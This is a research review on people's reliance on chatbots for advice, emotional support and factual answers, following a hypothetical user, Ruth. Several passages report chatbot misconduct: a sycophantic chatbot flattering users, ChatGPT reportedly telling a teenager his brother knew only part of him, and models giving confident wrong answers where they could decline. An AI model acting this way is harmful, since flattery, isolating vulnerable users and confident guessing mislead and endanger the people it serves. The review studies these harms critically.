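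Flattery more clearly affected whom people wanted to ask for advice. After the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing those interactions with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

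The five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that repeated advice from a chatbot can have a similar effect even when the researchers haven't set it up to flatter. In one group the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, in another it didn't, and in a third it worked from a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand.

At first, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them. The researchers suggest that advice can feel presumptuous when it comes from a stranger who already seems to know you. Willingness then rose fastest in the questionnaire group. In Luettgau's trial, by contrast, personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice. The studies measured different things. Luettgau asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut asked them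 the same day how they felt about the advice.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people than at the start. In the third, the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers suspect that a chatbot working from questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, than one that remembers the previous day's conversation. They did not test this explanation, and because every group used a chatbot, they can't be sure that the advice caused the decline.

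## Turning to a chatbot for emotional support

Near midnight, Ruth asks a chatbot to help her answer her sister's message about the funeral, and adds that she feels sick with shame for staying away. The chatbot drafts a reply. It also tells her that many people withdraw when they are grieving, and she feels a little better. The next night she doesn't need help with writing, but she opens the chatbot and tells it about her day.

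### From a task to comfort

Ruth has followed the route that Shi and colleagues describe in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*. In another of their examples, a worker asking for help with a tense email vents about a colleague while explaining the background. The chatbot replies with sympathy or suggests another way to see the dispute, and the worker says more. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, which begin with a shared task and change when one colleague mentions something personal and gets a warm response.

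They also argue that people return to a chatbot that has comforted them, which would be another case of path dependence. Someone who has felt understood by a chatbot expects to feel understood again, so returning to it seems easier and asking a friend seems harder. The researchers expect this effect to be stronger with chatbots than between people because a chatbot always answers, but they cite no study that compares the two.

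In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They found that relationships often grew out of practical use, among people who had not been looking for a companion.

But the forum leaves out everyone who vented to a chatbot about an email and then thought no more about it. It had about 27,000 members, so even if all of them had started with a work task, they would amount to roughly one in 26,000 of the 700 million people using ChatGPT in July 2025. Members may also vote more for stories of accidental love than for stories of people who sought it. A language model classified the posts, and when the researchers repeated the work with a second model, the two sets of classifications agreed only moderately.

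Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) draws on a much broader sample of about 4.5 million conversations. It classed 2.9% of them as affective, meaning that the person came to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. Longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship. Anthropic gives no figure for this, but it can't have been common, because companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. It also didn't link conversations by the same person, so it couldn't tell whether people came back for comfort the next day, as Ruth did.

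For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. It used software to look for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most people rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

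The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these people's lives caused the rise. They may also have missed earlier changes, since people were already heavy users when they entered the study. Still, if ordinary use reliably led to emotional use, more of them should have shown a rise.

### Choosing a chatbot or a person

A second paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tests how one emotional conversation affects the choice of whom to talk to next. It reports three studies with 1,951 people in all. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The first study ended there. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, told them which they had, and had the pair exchange messages for five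 minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions to be supportive as the human listeners. After exclusions, 944 people remained in this part of the analysis.

In each study, between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI. Those who chose it expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, by nearly two points on a seven-point scale, but not more supportive. Those who chose a human listener expected much more support from a person than from the AI, and no difference in judgment.

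Among those who had chosen the AI, people who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied with the conversation on a seven-point scale than people who got a human. They also enjoyed it more and felt more empathy from their partner. Those who had chosen a human didn't rate the AI significantly higher on empathy or enjoyment, though they were about half a point more satisfied with it. Many earlier studies found AI replies more supportive than human ones. Those studies usually didn't let participants choose or tell them who had written the reply, so much of the AI's average advantage may come from people who would have chosen an AI.

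Choosing an AI doesn't necessarily make its support better. The researchers randomly assigned each person's partner, but not whether the person chose an AI, and people who choose an AI may already like talking to one. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic towards people who had chosen an AI and people who hadn't, so the two groups seem to have reacted differently to similar replies. The human listeners were also strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, and a friend or relative might have done better.

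After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human. The published group sizes also make it possible to work out what each group had chosen at the start:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
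|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

So most of the gap came from people who had talked to a stranger and became more willing to talk to one again. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. People who talked to the AI did come to think better of it, rating its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected to, whichever partner they had wanted. But the experiments show path dependence in both directions, and five minutes with a sympathetic human was enough to make some people more willing to choose a human again.

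Human listeners were also 1.2 points less judgmental than participants had feared. This suggests that people who turn to a chatbot to avoid judgment might have less reason to do so after one conversation with a person. The result may not carry over to family, because a stranger in an experiment has no opinion about family matters such as who should have arranged the funeral.

### A month of daily conversations

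Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned some to personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and some to non-personal ones, such as budgeting. Others could talk about whatever they liked.

Before and after, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human or both:

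| Assigned conversations | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In the personal group, preference for a chatbot rose by 11.6 percentage points and preference for a human fell by 10.3. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day but barely changed, so familiarity alone can't explain the shift. The groups started from different levels, but the shift remained when the researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI.

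Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people ticked a human than a chatbot. Some of those who newly ticked a chatbot may have been adding it to their friends rather than replacing them. But fewer people ticked a human than before, so some had stopped doing so.

The open-ended group most directly tests the idea that people start using chatbots for support without intending to. Nobody told these participants to discuss their feelings, and only about 10% of their conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Yet their preference for a chatbot rose almost as much as the personal group's. Their preference for a human fell by less, and not by significantly more than in the non-personal group. A little emotional conversation may be enough to make people see a chatbot as a reasonable confidant without lowering their view of human ones.

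The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose a chatbot at the end. The validation may have persuaded them, or people who are comfortable confiding in a chatbot may tell it more and so give it more feelings to validate.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the study. Most of the others missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked the conversations had more reason to stop, so the shift might have been smaller if everyone had stayed. Participants also earned $100 for finishing, while people who use a chatbot at home have no payment to keep them going when the conversations become dull.

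A smaller study had similar results. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra and Hernandez (2025) encouraged 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations over five weeks. The participants' perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points, and they became more comfortable seeking personal help from it than 60 others who carried on as usual.

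### Loneliness, dependence and time with other people

The OpenAI and MIT trial also measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Its results look very different depending on whether one compares the groups the researchers created or people who chose to spend different amounts of time with the chatbot.

In their summary of the trial, Phang and colleagues reported some differences between the assigned groups after adjusting for time spent. For example, people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Such adjustments can mislead, because the assigned topic may itself affect how long someone talks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial's main report, found no significant effects of the assigned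 conditions in its revised version. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that a few minutes of personal conversation a day makes people lonelier within a month.

Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. These changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects because every group used it. Filling in questionnaires for four weeks, or a change in the weather, could also have caused them.

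The results for time spent are more worrying. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a small number used it far more. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues likewise found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

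But nobody assigned these people to be heavy users. Suppose Ruth's closest friend moves abroad in the second week of such a trial. Ruth sees fewer people, feels lonelier and spends more evenings talking to ChatGPT. She would end up among the heavy users with bad outcomes even if the conversations had done her no harm, or had helped. Heavy use could equally be what makes her lonelier, if she talks to ChatGPT until two in the morning and is then too tired to meet anyone. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary use at random, for instance by capping it for some people.

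*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another month-long randomised study, in which researchers varied how strongly an AI tried to build a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions made people feel more positive at first, but this effect wore off, and after a month there was no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

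The same study found that people who had discussed emotional issues for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month had improved a little, while those who discussed their emotions were no better or worse off. Daily emotional conversations therefore didn't appear to help, but the result isn't evidence that they did harm.

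### Better moods, and people with no one else to ask

People often feel better straight after talking to a chatbot. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed set topics with a chatbot and 193 others wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group was happier afterwards on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was greatest for painful ones such as guilt and depression. The chatbot matched its tone to the person's but was usually somewhat more positive. When the topic was painful, people's own messages gradually became more positive too.

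Journaling was a weak comparison because participants spent about a minute on each topic and wrote around 12 words, whereas a chatbot conversation lasted five minutes. Someone who writes "I let my sister down at Dad's funeral" and then has to stop has had time to recall the feeling but not to work through it. The experiment shows that a chatbot can improve a bad mood it has just asked people to recall. It didn't test whether a longer journal entry or a phone call would have worked as well.

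Anthropic found that, in everyday use, people's messages became slightly more positive during coaching, counselling and similar conversations. This may be partly because people usually describe the problem first and then discuss it in calmer language. The finding also doesn't show how people felt afterwards. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these conversations, mostly for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic says this lets people raise painful subjects without fear of being judged, but may also get them used to a degree of unconditional support that friends rarely provide.

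Some trials have found benefits that last longer than a conversation, though mainly with chatbots designed for the purpose. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress. The main measurement was taken a week later. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit may have come from having any conversation about the breakup. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students with a well-being app called Flourish than among students without it. The researchers suspect this was partly because the app prompted students to do things with or for other people, such as expressing gratitude. A general-purpose chatbot may never give such prompts.

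Trials of such apps may also overstate the benefit people would get at home. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot use among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, notes that people use self-guided mental health tools far less in ordinary life than in trials. By contrast, people already use general-purpose chatbots a great deal, but few trials have tested them as a source of support.

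As the title of that study suggests, some people turn to a chatbot because they don't want to burden others. Without one, they might tell nobody. Experiments that compare a chatbot with a human listener don't reflect this situation, because the researchers provide the listener. If Ruth would otherwise lie awake alone, talking to a chatbot could still be much better than nothing, even if it is worse than talking to her cousin.

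Using chatbots for support doesn't always go with isolation, either. In a 2026 survey of young adults, users were also more likely to talk to friends and family, but no more likely to talk to professionals. Perhaps chatbots help some people find words they can then use with a friend. A simpler explanation is that people who like to talk about their problems may do so with everyone. The lack of a link with professional help is more troubling, since a friend and a chatbot could both respond kindly to symptoms that need treatment.

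### When comfort becomes over-reliance

Comfort, like an apology, has no correct version to check it against, and it isn't obvious how much is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at how someone relies on a chatbot instead of how much. It defines over-reliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens someone's independence. Ruth could talk to a chatbot every night for a month after a death without meeting this definition, but she would start to meet it after only a week if she stopped answering her cousin's calls because the chatbot was easier.

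The researchers tested the idea on conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours relevant to over-reliance appeared in 63% of non-roleplay conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Signs of harm, such as withdrawal from other people, appeared in 10.5% of conversations. So most conversations containing a warning sign showed no visible harm, although transcripts would miss much of what happens offline. The participants had chosen companion apps and were willing to share their conversations, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude.

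A general-purpose chatbot can still encourage an exclusive bond. Shi and colleagues cite US Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, ChatGPT told Raine that his brother knew only the side Raine chose to show him, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. One case can't show how common such replies are, and a death rarely has a single cause. But the reply has the quality Nguyen and colleagues warn about, because it offered comfort while making his brother seem less worth talking to.

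### Stated preferences and actual behaviour

Participants in the 28-day trial who ticked "chatbot" were predicting what they would do. Their choice had no consequences for them, and they had just spent a month in a study about chatbots. When they actually needed support, they might call a friend out of habit, while those who ticked "human" might not be able to reach anyone.

People's ratings of support don't predict very well which support they choose. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht in which people tended to choose human empathy even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. A person may want to hear from someone who cares, even if the message is clumsier.

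In the month-long trial, assignment to personal conversations changed whom people said they would turn to, but Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of assignment on how much people socialised. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, too, flattery changed whom people wanted to ask for advice but not how much time they spent with others. Neither trial followed people long enough to tell whether their behaviour would change later, or whether the change in preference would fade once the daily reminders stopped.

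Asking people how much time they spend with others could also miss an important change in what they talk about. Ruth might still see her cousin every Sunday but no longer mention her sister. The number of visits would be the same, but the cousin would have lost the chance to help, and perhaps to confide something in return. Shi and colleagues point out that people form and deepen relationships partly by asking for support. To detect this loss, researchers would have to ask people what they talk about, and preferably ask their friends and relatives too.

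There is little long-term evidence even for chatbots built to provide support. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed participants for eight weeks or less, so the benefits may fade, or too few trials may have followed people long enough to detect them.

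Studies of companion apps have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or do something without AI for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less interaction with other people.

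The second study lasted much longer, but it didn't assign anyone to use Character.AI, so it has the same problem as the comparison of heavy and light ChatGPT users. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who left. Some may have deleted the app and gone back to their friends, and others may have been too unhappy to respond.

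## Why people accept answers without checking them

Some of the questions Ruth might ask a chatbot have right answers. If she decides to pay her sister back for half of the funeral, she may ask what the flowers probably cost, or what she owes after the deposit is subtracted. She could check both answers against the invoices. Researchers who study over-reliance prefer questions like these because they can tell when the chatbot was wrong and whether the person accepted its answer.

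### Measuring reliance

Most of these studies record a person's answer before and after the advice. Suppose Ruth guesses that the flowers cost £100, the chatbot estimates £200, and she settles on £170. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance from her first answer to the advice that she moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer) = (170 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.7

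In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who made forecasts with recommendations from two AI systems still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. A weight of 0 on the advice would mean that a person ignored it, and a weight of 1 that they adopted it completely.

The weight measures how much someone changed their estimate, but not whether the change was wise. If the invoice turns out to be for £190, Ruth changed hers too little, and if it is for £110, she changed it far too much.

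When answers are simply right or wrong, researchers can calculate an over-reliance rate. They take the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and calculate how often the person switched to the wrong answer. They need the first answer because someone whose final answer matches the AI's may have chosen it before seeing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the reverse, the share of these cases in which people kept their right answer.

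Some studies define over-reliance differently, which can change the result a lot. Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 60 questions. She is right on 20 of them but switches to the AI's wrong answer on five of those. The AI is right on another 30. Both are wrong on the last 10, and she switches to the AI's answer on six of those. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) would count all 11 switches to a wrong AI answer, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* would count only the five where she gave up a right answer, but divide them by all 60 disagreements.

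| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up, where she was right and the AI wrong | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Switches to wrong advice, where the AI was wrong | 11 / 30 | 37% |
| Right answers given up, out of all disagreements | 5 / 60 | 8% |

The person behaves the same way in all three rows, so the gap between a rate of 8% in one study and 37% in another may not reflect any difference between the people studied.

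### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave tested how readily people adopt wrong answers. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

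In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong.

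People opened the chatbot for only about half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77%, against 65% for people working alone), and their confidence didn't reliably fall when more of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after each question, and it was about equally high whether the advice had been right or wrong.

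That experiment also gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. They still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% for everyone else. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear which helped.

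Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which probably overstates how often people failed to think. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have worked through the problem, got it wrong and taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation. The experiments didn't record people's answers before they saw the chatbot's, so they can't provide an over-reliance rate. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it means that wrong advice led people to miss about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise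 have got right.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when an AI system offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

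In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left their money unchanged if they declined. The table gives the share of questions people declined in the last two experiments, which reminded these participants of the payments at every question:

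| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, payment | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| Advice shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% |

Paying people made them a little more willing to admit ignorance, but taking the AI away had a much larger effect. Payment also led them to ask for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to get more answers right when they had AI.

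People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right. Without payment, they answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without AI. So some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards their adviser's opinion.

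But participants may have been right to answer, given what they believed. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever someone is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, but they were right 17% of the time and lost money. They mistakenly expected an AI system to know the colour of a cartoon turtle, and nobody had warned them that it wouldn't. The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that was usually right. If they did, their greater willingness to answer would often be an improvement.

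### When checking costs more than it saves

Nobody can check everything, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people with limited time and attention may accept an answer because verifying it would take more effort than they can spare. This can be a reasonable choice. On average, checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking

Suppose Ruth often asks a chatbot to work out what she owes on a bill. It gets 5% of these sums wrong, she would notice 60% of the errors if she checked, and an error she missed would cost her £200. Checking takes a quarter of an hour, which she values at £5. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × £200 = £6, so she should check. If a better model gets only 2% of the sums wrong, the gain falls to £2.40 and she should stop checking.

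Over 100 bills, the better model would still make two mistakes, costing her £400 if she checked nothing. Checking all 100 would save her £240 on average but take £500 worth of her time. She is right not to check, but she won't know which two bills are wrong.

Not everyone follows the rule exactly, but people do seem to respond to the factors it includes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research suggesting that people rely less blindly on AI when they stand to gain a lot from a correct answer, as with an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as in judging the mood of a tweet. The payments in both sets of experiments also reduced blind reliance. Shaw and Nave found that a time limit of 30 seconds per question, which leaves less time for checking, reduced the share of cases in which people rejected wrong advice and got the question right by about 12 percentage points,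 to 6%. Advice about people's own lives may be an exception, since the participants in Luettgau's trial followed even the most consequential advice most of the time.

The rule can also mislead Ruth even if she applies it carefully, because she has to estimate the error rate from the errors she notices. If the chatbot gets five sums in 100 wrong and she catches three, she may conclude that its error rate is 3%. Checking then appears to gain her only £3.60, so she stops, although at the true rate of 5% she should have continued. Once she stops, she sees no errors, so the chatbot seems even more accurate.

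Her ability to catch errors may also fade. Suppose that after a year without checking, she would notice only 30% of them. Even if the chatbot went back to getting 5% wrong, checking would gain her £3, less than the £5 it costs. Checking would no longer be worthwhile because she had stopped doing it. This is another form of path dependence. The rule leaves it out because it includes only the errors each check catches, not the practice she gets from checking.

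Psychologists described a similar decline in scrutiny, called automation complacency, long before chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes people examining automated aids less closely as they trust them more. They also cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer errors with automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. This fits the effect of payment on people given AI advice.

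People can also trust an algorithm too little. After seeing it make a mistake, they often avoid it even where it would help them, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. One obvious error might therefore change Ruth's habits more than the small ones she never notices.

There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which linked regular use of AI to worse detection when the doctors worked without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who built software quickly with AI until, in the eighth week, simple changes began to break things. None of them could explain why they had designed the system that way. One team is weak evidence, but the case shows how a loss of understanding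 can stay hidden while the results are good. The students found out when their software stopped working, but a person who has lost the ability to check a bill may get no such signal.

### What hides an error

Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language suggests a mind behind it, but a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how models present invented facts as confidently as real ones, and how readers take the absence of words like "perhaps" as a sign of certainty. Training may encourage this confident tone, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. Professionals can be fooled too. In one case Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

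A model can also guess without saying so, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

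These percentages are shares of the questions a chatbot can't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two chatbots can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30, which gives about 18 wrong answers among 88, or one in five. The other does so on 4% of them, which gives about one wrong answer among 71. With Ruth's other figures unchanged, checking an answer from the first chatbot would gain her about £24, and checking one from the second about £2. She should check the first chatbot's answers but not the second's, although both can answer the same number of questions correctly and neither marks its guesses.

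An explanation doesn't necessarily expose a mistake, because a model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to rely on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. People who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so this finding doesn't show that looking at it made them more careful.

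People also find it harder to spot errors in an answer they like. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. If the total on the funeral bill is about what Ruth expected, she may not notice that the chatbot subtracted the deposit twice.

Finally, people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are worst at checking the answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people without expertise rely more on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. Their chance of catching an error is low when the error rate may be high. They may not realise this, since access to AI raised people's confidence in both sets of experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things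 themselves.

Better models will make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining ones will be more convincing and so harder to detect. Both changes make checking less useful. If people respond by trusting chatbots with more important matters, the rare errors they miss could do more harm than the frequent ones did.

### Whether the experiments exaggerate

One objection to these findings is that researchers planted the errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was almost always wrong. People used to getting good answers from a chatbot would expect the same in the laboratory and be misled. Participants also had little at stake and no particular interest in the questions. Similar limitations are common in the field. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined, 20 used people without relevant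 expertise, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

The objection is right about how much harm such errors do. In Shaw and Nave's own data, people with the chatbot did better on average, even though half its answers were wrong. They scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people followed advice just as readily at other levels of accuracy, a chatbot would improve their scores as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%. Someone who always followed that chatbot would make far fewer mistakes than someone who never used it.

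The objection is weaker against the finding that people miss most errors. Chatbots are wrong more often in the laboratory than in ordinary use, but people don't necessarily miss a larger share of the errors there. If people miss 80% of errors, they accept 40 wrong answers in 100 from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and four in 100 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. The share they miss could even be higher in ordinary use, because people have less reason to look for errors when there are few. Participants who were told after every question whether they had been right still followed most of the wrong advice, and people rarely get such feedback in ordinary life.

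Other evidence suggests that people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, advice made no clear difference to how much people gave to charity. These participants were deciding what was right or how to spend their own money, and many probably already had an opinion to compare with the advice, unlike someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is.

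Records from outside the laboratory don't yet show how common over-reliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. Reports involving over-reliance grew in number as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of the total over the decade to 2025. But the database covers all kinds of AI, and it leaves out errors that went unnoticed or unreported. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence of over-reliance on chatbots in everyday use, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable measures. A better test would be to insert a few harmless errors into the answers of a chatbot that people already use for their own work, and record how many they catch.

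### An apology has no answer key

Even that test would need errors that someone could recognise. There is no single correct way to write Ruth's apology or to comfort someone for an evening, so researchers can't calculate an over-reliance rate for either.

People often have no answer of their own before they ask a chatbot. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that this may be true of students who are still learning. Ruth is in the same position when she asks a chatbot to write an apology she hasn't drafted herself. A researcher could make her write a draft first and measure how much of it stayed in the final version, but she doesn't write a draft first at home.

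Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance in such cases by its results, if necessary days or weeks later. It would count as over-reliance if the person didn't achieve what they wanted. This works fairly well for a job application, but for the apology it depends on what Ruth wanted. If she wanted her sister to ring, the chatbot's letter succeeded if her sister rings. But Ruth may have wanted to face up to having stayed away from the funeral. In that case the letter may have failed even if her sister rings, and only Ruth can know whether it did.

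## What reviewing one's own delegation would require

If Ruth is the only person who can know whether the letter did what she wanted, only she can judge whether to keep asking a chatbot for such letters. But she feels relieved when the letter is finished at midnight, and a month later she may feel that she avoided something. She needs some way to decide which reaction should count.

### Endorsement on reflection

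For tasks with no right answer, a reasonable standard is endorsement on reflection, which means that reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it after informed and unhurried thought. Anthropic uses a similar standard for reliance on Claude. To be informed, Ruth would need to know roughly what she has delegated, what resulted and what else she could do. She wouldn't need to know everything, because then nobody could meet the standard. Her relief at midnight doesn't count as approval, because it didn't come from unhurried thought.

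The standard owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. In his terms, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain them, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open the chatbot. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. In a second-order volition, the person also wants that first-order desire to lead to action. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

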